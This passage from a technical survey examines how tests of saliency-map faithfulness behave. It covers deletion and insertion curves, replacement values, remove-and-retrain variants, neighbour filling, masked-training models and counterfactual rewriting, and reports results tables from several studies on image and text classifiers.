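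The correction doesn't affect their main conclusion, that the best method depends on the replacement even for a linear model. But the proposition doesn't apply to the noise in their experiments, which overwrites a pixel instead of adding to it. On a linear model, overwriting features with uniform noise between 0 and 1 would favour ranking them by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), which measures contribution rather than sensitivity.

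The expression wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) is also the integrated gradients score with r as the reference input. On a linear model, integrated gradients therefore always gets the best possible deletion result if its reference input matches the replacement value, and may do worse if it doesn't. Matching the two could also help on deep networks, which aren't linear. RISE, for example, makes its maps by dimming parts of the image towards zero, and the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues sets pixels to zero. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Part of that difference may come from the shared replacement value.

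### Rankings on trained networks

Picard and colleagues compared over 15 saliency methods on ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 replacement schemes. Some schemes filled the removed pixels with a single colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour, while others used random noise, shuffled pixels or scrambled the image's frequencies. The deletion rankings changed considerably from one scheme to another, and were similarly unstable on a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were much steadier, although less so on the transformer.

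FORGrad's tests subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, a difference that an earlier study had proposed as a more stable measure. Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of replacement schemes and found that the difference still depended on which one was used.

Wickstrøm and colleagues show how someone could exploit this freedom. They tested three methods on MNIST and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

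| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Kernel SHAP estimates contributions from the model's response to many combinations of features. Changing the replacement from noise to blur moves layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first. On a dataset of chest X-rays, choosing among three patch sizes, three replacements and two ways of normalising the map could put any of the three methods first. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first even when the settings were chosen to favour another method, so the risk that these choices determine the ranking varies with the data.

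They propose ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a setting that favors a particular method, but it also averages over settings that measure different things. A method that is best for sensitivity and another that is best for contribution could both end up in the middle of the ranking.

Møller and colleagues found a stable ranking with three methods on ConvNeXt. The table gives insertion minus deletion, where higher is better.

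| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM is their own method, a network that they train to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. The methods rank in the same order in every row, but RISE's lead over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Ra-NEM's lead is less surprising, because its training used all three replacements. Large differences between methods can therefore persist when the replacement changes, but a comparison of 15 methods is bound to include many small differences.

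### Removing information without creating a strange image

Images with deleted pixels are often out of distribution, meaning unlike those the network was trained on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that deletion curves reflect this difference as well as the loss of evidence, and attributes the difference to isolated pixels. A map that scatters its top scores may therefore have an advantage over one that concentrates them, because deleting scattered pixels breaks up more of the picture.

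Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features rather than the raw pixels. They found that the insertion and deletion tests collect most of their score on very different kinds of images. They report that 80% of the insertion score arises on out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score arises on images that are still close to normal. The 80% figure is partly a product of the method, because they marked the steps in which each test accumulates 80% of its area and then checked how unusual the images were at those steps.

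This may explain why insertion rankings are stable. Insertion starts from an image with no original detail, so a map scores well if restoring its top-ranked pixels quickly makes the image look normal again, whatever the replacement value. The stability is therefore weak evidence that insertion measures faithfulness.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, since deletion starts from the real image. It also reports that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore more of the secondary information. FORGrad's mixed results with random noise as the replacement, described earlier, fit this pattern.

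Deletion needs a replacement that removes information. Picard and colleagues fed a ResNet-50 images made entirely of replacement values and found that it confidently assigned classes to most of them. An image that looks blank to a person can still contain evidence for some class. They also found a trade-off among existing schemes, since those that lowered the network's outputs most also produced the strangest images. A generative model that fills in a plausible background may restore the evidence that was deleted. For example, if a network identifies huskies by the snow around them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

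They therefore designed a replacement image for each network, which is blank from that network's point of view. It minimises

‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of activations that the network's final layer receives. If these are all zero, the outputs depend only on the final layer's constant terms. To keep the image natural-looking, they fixed the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and let the optimiser change only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. The images came out very different for different networks.

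This replacement removed more information than the existing schemes while staying closer to the training data. But its design makes success on both criteria likely. Zero activations remove almost all the evidence by definition, and Picard and colleagues note that zero activations also limit the distance to the nearest training image. A half-finished deletion also mixes patches of the original with patches of the blank image, and the mixture can be strange even if neither source is. Testing whether this replacement ranks saliency maps more accurately would require a model whose important features are known.

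### Masking patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers can remove a patch without replacing its pixels. They divide the image into patches and update each patch's representation with a weighted mixture of the others, a process called attention. Attention masking sets the weights of the removed patches to zero, so they don't affect the calculation.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this with three replacement values on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Black was ten standard deviations below the mean intensity and white was ten above, both outside the range of the test scans.

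| Map | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients position by position.)

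With black masking, Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the difference is 0.176. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered where they were. If the patches made the network output the same three probabilities for every scan, the average over the three classes would be exactly 1/3, because the probabilities add up to 1. All the results with black masking are close to 1/3, between 0.346 and 0.358.

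Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform much like a random order under fixed-intensity replacement. This fits the results for black masks, but Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.077 with white masks and by 0.153 with the scan's minimum intensity. They also say that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places in every column, with overlapping confidence intervals. Here, the replacement most clearly affects whether the test can distinguish a useful map from a random one.

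Attention masking isn't a perfect way to remove patches either. A network trained only on whole images may react oddly when patches are missing, and the method isn't available for convolutional networks. The random order's higher score suggests that masking disrupts the rest of the calculation less, which is the better argument for using it.

The study also examines whether maps made for one class can be fairly compared with maps that are the same for every class. Grad-CAM explains the output for a chosen class, whereas a map of raw attention weights, such as last-layer attention, shows where the network attends regardless of class. Deletion tracks the confidence for one class, so it favours maps made for that class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes to make class-agnostic versions, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative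 values wouldn't cancel.

| Map, with attention masking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, class-specific | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, class-agnostic | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout, class-specific | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient attention rollout, class-agnostic | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |

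Without class information, Grad-CAM does worse than last-layer attention and not much better than a random order. Some of its original lead evidently came from explaining the right class. It is hard to say how much, because the conversion both averages the classes and changes how signs are treated, and either step could damage the map. Poolpol and colleagues present the conversion as a simple way to compare the two groups and do not claim that it is optimal.

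The classifier had an accuracy of only 0.57 on 116 test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful map should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one. That is true of the maps, but the test may work less well on a weak model. If the model's confidence in its prediction is low to begin with, it has less room to fall. Samek and colleagues found that their removal score rose and fell with a network's accuracy during training, so such a score reflects the model as well as the map. The results from this one classifier may not carry over to more accurate ones.

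### The same output by a different route

A high insertion score means that the restored pixels are enough to bring back the output. But Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that a network can produce this output from different internal features than it used for the original image. They call this pathway rerouting.

For example, suppose a network computes its score for "dog" as 8 · fur + 8 · stripes, where fur and stripes are internal units that respond to fur and to a striped texture. The original photograph gives fur = 1 and stripes = 0, so the score is 8. A masked version shows little fur, but the edges of the mask happen to form stripes, so fur = 0.1, stripes = 0.9 and the score is again 8. In an insertion test, the restored pixels would count as sufficient evidence for "dog", although the network recognised the original by its fur. Switching off the fur unit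 reveals the difference, because it lowers the original's score to 0 but the masked version's only to 7.2.

Zhang and McMillan apply this idea to real networks. For each image, they switch off channels in the last block of feature layers, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most, until the probability has fallen to half or less. They then repeat the insertion test with the same channels switched off and calculate

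ρ = insertion area with the channels off / normal insertion area

A high ρ means that the insertion score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction.

To see what kinds of masks get high insertion scores, they built EQO, a method that searches for such masks directly. They also made a constrained version that blocks any search step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The table gives results for VGG16 on 3,000 ImageNet images.

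| Map | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.79 |
| EQO, constrained | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.39 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.36 |

Unconstrained EQO has by far the best insertion score, but it keeps 79% of that score when the channels that supported the original prediction are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the drops for the other methods come from losing those particular channels.

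A second experiment started from a black image, which contains no evidence for any class. For each of the 999 classes that VGG16 didn't already predict for this image, the search looked for a mask that would make the network predict it. Unconstrained EQO found one for 94.7% of the classes, and the constrained version for 0.1%. The replacement value wasn't black, so a mask could create a pattern from the two colours. This is an extreme case of the balloon problem described by Petsiuk and colleagues, because the mask itself supplies the evidence.

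Unconstrained EQO has the worst deletion score in the table, which is a partial warning. But when the two scores are combined as insertion minus deletion, it still comes first with 0.544, compared with 0.395 for the constrained version and 0.351 for Grad-CAM, even though its map relies most on rerouting. This matters for any method that someone tunes or trains on these scores, including Ra-NEM. Ra-NEM may have less opportunity to exploit them, because it predicts its map in one pass instead of searching for a mask for each image. Møller and colleagues also tested its stability and its response to randomised weights, but neither test shows which internal features produce the output during insertion.

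Ordinary saliency maps show no comparable sign of rerouting. Their ρ values, about 0.34 to 0.46 on the two main networks, are close to what the original image would give, because the chosen channels are those whose removal at least halves that image's class probability. ρ treats the calculation on the original image as the standard, but any masking changes the internal activations to some extent, and no fixed value of ρ marks the point at which the change becomes a failure. On a vision transformer, a version of ρ that masks patches gave 0.453 for unconstrained EQO, slightly below the values for two established methods. The black-image experiment on the same network separated the two versions of EQO much more clearly, with success rates of 99.5% for the unconstrained version and 0.1% for the constrained one.

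## Making removal fair: retraining, filling in, and models trained with missing inputs

Deleting part of an image can lower the model's output because information is lost or because the altered image is unusual. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out part of an image skews predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the network to use the part that remains.

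Retraining can separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs then classified only 0.5% of them correctly, down from 76.68%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of gaps reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, and most of the original network's failure came from the unfamiliar gaps.

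### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this idea into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

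The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. They ran the test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. Two controls, a random pixel order and a Sobel edge filter, did not use the original network. The table gives the accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels removed.

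| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

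Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradient map of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the copies instead of the average. Both did far better than the random order, while the three basic methods did worse. Hooker and colleagues write that this held for the basic methods at every level of removal, but in their full results guided backpropagation did slightly better than the random order at 10% removal on all three datasets.

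Much of this ranking comes from preprocessing. The basic maps kept their signs, so the test removed pixels with large positive derivatives first and pixels with large negative derivatives last. Squaring the maps, which removes the signs, made all three basic methods slightly better than random. The claim that the gradient is worse than random therefore applies to the signed gradient, not to the unsigned map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced.

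The order of squaring and averaging matters even more. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed maps, left an accuracy of 83.14% on Food 101 after 90% of the pixels had gone, compared with 8.34% for the squared version. The three averaged maps have a simple relationship, because the mean of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

squared SmoothGrad = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

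Suppose one pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, while another pixel's derivative is always 1. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, and squared SmoothGrad gives them 9 and 1, so the ranking reverses. Hooker and colleagues found that the mean is often small compared with the typical size of the derivatives, which explains why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad produce similar maps. The same noisy gradients can give one of the worst results or one of the best, depending on how the method combines them.

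### A different network from the one explained

One objection to ROAR is that it makes the maps with one network and measures accuracy with another. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. On this account, ROAR measures how well a map locates information in the data, and a map of a well-trained network should locate it.

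But a network may use a feature that a retrained one can do without. Suppose the label depends only on z, n is noise, and the inputs are x₁ = z + n, x₂ = z + 2n and x₃ = n. The model f = x₁ − x₃ recovers z exactly, using x₃ to cancel the noise. Setting x₃ to 0 leaves z + n, which is often wrong. A model retrained without x₃ can learn 2x₁ − x₂, which also equals z, so its accuracy stays perfect. ROAR would therefore give a low score to a map that correctly ranks x₃ as highly as x₁.

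Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with a similar structure. Only four of the 16 features carry the signal, but all 16 share the same noise. The researchers treated removing the other 12 features first as the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this order, which they took as an error of the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. However, a least-squares model fitted to such data will generally use those 12 features to cancel the shared noise. Part of the early fall therefore reflected the model's actual use of them. ROAR's flat curve correctly reflected the lack of signal in those features, but it did not reflect the model's use of them.

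ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Sarpong and Commey note that this has kept such tests small in scale, but they still count them among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because they explicitly control for the change in the data. That judgement is fair if the question is where the information lies, but retraining produces a different network, which is a serious drawback when debugging a particular one.

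### Recomputing the map after each step

A film review may contain redundant words, such as "wonderful" and "loved", and a network may rely on only one of them. Masking that word and retraining may leave accuracy unchanged, because the new network can use the other.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed recursive ROAR. It masks the top 10% of the tokens (words or parts of words), retrains the network, makes new maps from the retrained network, masks the next 10%, and repeats this until no tokens are left. In the example, the second map should highlight the remaining word.

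Madsen and colleagues tried both versions on the 16-feature data, using the weights of a linear model as the map. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal result, but ordinary ROAR gave the weights a worse score. They attribute the difference to redundancy. The worse score also supports the objection to ROAR, since the weights describe the linear model exactly. Recursive ROAR avoids the penalty by making a new map for each new network. As they acknowledge, its result therefore measures how well a method works for an architecture rather than how faithful one map is to one trained network.

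To summarise a curve in one number, they divide the area between it and the random-masking curve by the largest area possible, which would occur if masking the first tokens immediately removed all useful information. A score of 100% is ideal, and 0% is no better than random.

They tested eight datasets with two architectures, and no method was best in every case. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a transformer, but −13.9% with an older recurrent network. On bAbI-3, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles, it scored −27.9% with RoBERTa, with a very wide margin of error, while the plain gradient scored 34.0%. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and its results rarely justified the difference.

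Masking can also reveal the label. Suppose the maps lead the tester to mask "bad" in every negative review but not in the positive ones. Any review in which "bad" is still visible must then be positive, and the retrained network can learn this. Madsen and colleagues observe that such leaks raise accuracy, so they can only make a map look less faithful than it is. But they can change the ranking of two methods if one leaks more than the other.

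### What the shape of a gap reveals

Some results from Hooker and colleagues suggest that images have the same problem. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the top-scoring pixels and removing the rest. On Birdsnap, networks given a random 10% of the pixels reached about 38% accuracy. Accuracy was 64.64% with SmoothGrad's highest-scoring 10% and 65.02% with its lowest-scoring 10%, close to the 66.65% for whole images. This may be partly because the lowest scores are large negative derivatives, which may also fall on the bird. But the positions of the remaining pixels could also reveal the class.

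Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this directly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels a map would remove. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

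They analysed the problem with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The last term is the information the mask would add once x′ is known, and it can cancel the second term.

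Suppose an object appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other, and a perfect map removes exactly the object. The remaining background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1 bit. If the gap is a grey patch, the mask is visible in x′ and knowing it adds no further information about the class, so the last term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A retrained network can then classify every image correctly, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. If the filling hides the gap completely, the last term becomes 1 bit and the total drops to the correct value of 0.

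Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot filled pixels. It made almost no errors when the fill was the mean colour, so the mask was still visible and little of the mask's contribution cancelled out.

### Filling the gaps from their surroundings

Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gaps less visibly. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

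xᵢⱼ = (1/6) · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If some neighbours are missing too, each has its own equation, and the computer solves the equations together. Adding a little random noise prevents a network from recognising the exact averages. When Rong and colleagues again trained a network to spot the filled pixels, it made many more mistakes than when the pixels were filled with the mean colour.

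Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first, with and without retraining. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour filling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
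| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, the smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last among four related methods if the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, but ranked best if the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both cases. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

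This is good evidence that visible gaps caused much of the earlier disagreement, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is correct, since two tests can agree because they share a bias. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

Neighbour filling also changes what the test measures, because the effect of replacing a pixel depends on how much the pixel differs from its replacement. In a smooth part of an image, a pixel nearly equals the average of its neighbours, so replacing it has almost no effect, however large its weight. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects more generally that most maps depend on a reference input, and that choosing replacement values separately from that reference can bias the evaluation. It also warns that generative models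 give less precise control over what is removed.

Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image if it is meant to remove as much information as possible. They don't yet trust image-dependent replacements for comparing saliency methods.

### Large gaps and blurred maps

Scattered gaps are much easier to fill than large ones, even for a network that has to learn how to fill them. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared removing random pixels with removing a single random rectangle on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. The table gives the accuracy in percent after retraining.

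| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither order contains information about a network, but the rectangle scores far better on ROAR. This could explain part of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these maps seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels all over the image. A random rectangle would have been a more demanding control than random pixels.

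Song and colleagues then slightly blurred the maps of several methods and repeated the test on three datasets. Blurring lowered the average accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby, lowered it in 74. With ROAD the figures were 78 and 76, so better filling didn't remove the effect. Many of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing the maps of its own method brought them level with the two best methods on ROAR.

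A filter whose only input is the map can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, and give an example in which a filter improves the score while destroying the information. Suppose the label equals the first of two features. An unfiltered map puts the feature the model relies on at the top, and half the time that is the second feature. A filter that always puts the first feature at the top gets a perfect ROAR score, but its map is the same for every model.

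The proof doesn't show that blurring makes real maps less faithful. Averaging can make information already in a noisy map easier to use, which is the usual argument for smoothing. The rectangle experiment is stronger evidence of a bias because there was no information for smoothing to bring out. The researchers recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. On unfiltered maps, a straight line relating smoothness to accuracy explained 82% to 95% of the variation.

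### Fine-tuning one network on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids training on gaps placed according to a saliency map. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with random gaps, up to a fixed share β of the pixels. The positions of these gaps are unrelated to the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from them. The same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

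The test has to produce similar gaps. It removes a random selection of the s highest-scoring pixels, never more than the share β of the whole image. For example, if an image has 1,024 pixels, β is 10% and the tester wants to remove half of the top 512, the limit reduces the number removed from 256 to 102. The test averages the accuracy over random selections, compares it with the accuracy on the full images, and repeats this for values of s from 5% to 95% of the image. A second version removes low-scoring pixels in the same way.

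To check whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues made maps of known relative quality by mixing noise into an established method's maps in six proportions, up to 100%. Removing the top-scoring pixels should reduce accuracy less when a map contains more noise, so the ideal correlation between the noise level and the fall in accuracy is −1. The table gives the results for ResNet image classifiers. "Random removal" is an earlier test that removes a random selection but doesn't fine-tune the network.

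| Map with added noise | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random removal | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, placing the noisiest first. Leakage could be the reason, because noise hides the outline of the removed region. A bias towards large gaps would have produced the opposite error, because noise also breaks up the gap. ROAR's biases therefore don't all favour the same maps.

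F-Fidelity did best overall, but removing a random selection without fine-tuning did equally well in three of the four rows. Fine-tuning clearly helped only in the other row, and even there it didn't recover the order perfectly. All four tests recovered the correct order when they removed low-scoring pixels instead. On the two text datasets, plain deletion was already almost perfect, so those results can't show an advantage for F-Fidelity.

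This validation improves on checking whether two tests agree, but it covers only one kind of error. A test that can distinguish a clean Grad-CAM map from a noisy one may still be unable to show whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients is more faithful. The known order also depends on the starting map being good, because adding noise to a map unrelated to the network wouldn't make it less faithful. The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original network than a retrained one, but it still isn't the network people will use.

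### Building the test into the model

The copy is unnecessary if the network in use has learned to handle missing inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) describes such a network, built from RoBERTa, which learned language by guessing masked words. Ordinary fine-tuning for a classification task can make RoBERTa forget how to handle masks, so the researchers leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model.

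They tried this on 16 classification datasets, including film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a text and pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases. Accuracy on ordinary text didn't fall, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, the models did at least as well as always guessing the most common class, whereas ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse.

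That check covers only fully masked text, so Madsen and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activations. They recorded the distribution of these activations on randomly masked validation texts, then tested whether the activations for texts masked according to each saliency map came from the same distribution. The two could differ because saliency maps mask words systematically, while training used random masks. The test consistently found no significant difference only for the models trained with masks, and even for those models a difference could still exist.

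With this model, the tester can mask 10% of the tokens, make a new map, mask the next 10% and so on, as in recursive ROAR but without retraining. The table gives scores in percent on the same scale, for film reviews (SST-2) and reasoning puzzles (bAbI-2).

| Map | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, unsigned | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
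| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Scores can exceed 100% because removing inputs according to a signed map can take out the evidence for the correct label and leave the evidence against it. The model then predicts the wrong label and does worse than it would with no text. Keeping the signs more than doubled the score of integrated gradients on SST-2 but made gradient times input worse than random, so here too the right preprocessing depends on the method.

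Beam search looks for the masking order that scores best on this test, so its top score isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. Masking one token at a time also resembles the test in part, and unlike a gradient, it measures the effect of a large change. Madsen and colleagues suggest that training with masks makes the maps themselves more faithful. They can't verify this by comparing the results with ordinary fine-tuning, because the test isn't valid for a model that hasn't learned to handle masks.

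The main limit is that the method can't test an existing model that wasn't trained this way, and training with masks may change which words a model relies on. The method also suits models like RoBERTa better than models that write text one token at a time, which don't normally learn from masked text.

### Rewriting the text instead of masking it

For models that predict the next token, another option is to replace the important words with others. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model as an editor. They mask the top-scoring 10% of tokens and have the editor fill them in so that the text fits the second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. A map is better if the editor has to change fewer tokens to change the prediction.

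They tested this on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, one fine-tuned for each task and the other trained only to follow instructions. They measured how probable each altered text was under the model, and counted it as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-following version, on film reviews with a gradient map, 94.8% of the masked texts were out of distribution, compared with 19.9% of those with words deleted and 1.4% to 8.3% of the rewritten ones, depending on the editor. For the fine-tuned version, nearly all the texts were within distribution, however they were altered. But fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognising odd text, so this doesn't prove that masking is harmless for that version.

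The next table shows the average percentage of tokens that one of the editors had to replace in a film review before its label changed. Reviews whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Map | Fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, summed absolute values | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
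| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 |

Integrated gradients did no better than a random order here, possibly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its integral with only five steps instead of the usual 20 to 300. It did, however, beat the plain gradient on film reviews with the masked version of RoBERTa. On news articles, no method consistently beat the random order for the instruction-following model.

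*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the video input instead of retraining the model. It compares the result with random deletions of the same size, which is a useful control for any of these tests.

Rewriting keeps the text natural, but it adds new content as well as removing the old. Suppose a review reads "The plot was thin but I loved it", and a map wrongly ranks "plot" first. An editor that replaces "plot" with "terrible, boring plot" might change the prediction without touching "loved", the word the model relied on. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a similar risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. A low score then shows that new words in those positions can change the prediction, but not that the original words produced it.

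## Testing the test: chance, repeatability and agreement between scores

Deletion, retraining and rewriting tests all give each map or method a score. Testers can check how a random map scores, whether the result repeats across images, and whether other scores of the same property agree. A score that passes these checks may still not measure faithfulness, but if it fails one, testers can conclude less from it.

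### Comparing real maps with random ones

A random map contains no information about the network, so a useful test should clearly separate real maps from it. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) checked this for three common tests: deleting the top-scoring pixels, blurring them, or replacing them with the mean colour. They altered 10% to 50% of each image and recorded how often the predicted class changed. For each test, they rescaled the methods' results to run from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average result for the real maps and the result for the random one.

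| Alteration | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, deletion reached only 0.19, but the mean colour (0.54) did almost as well as inpainting (0.57).

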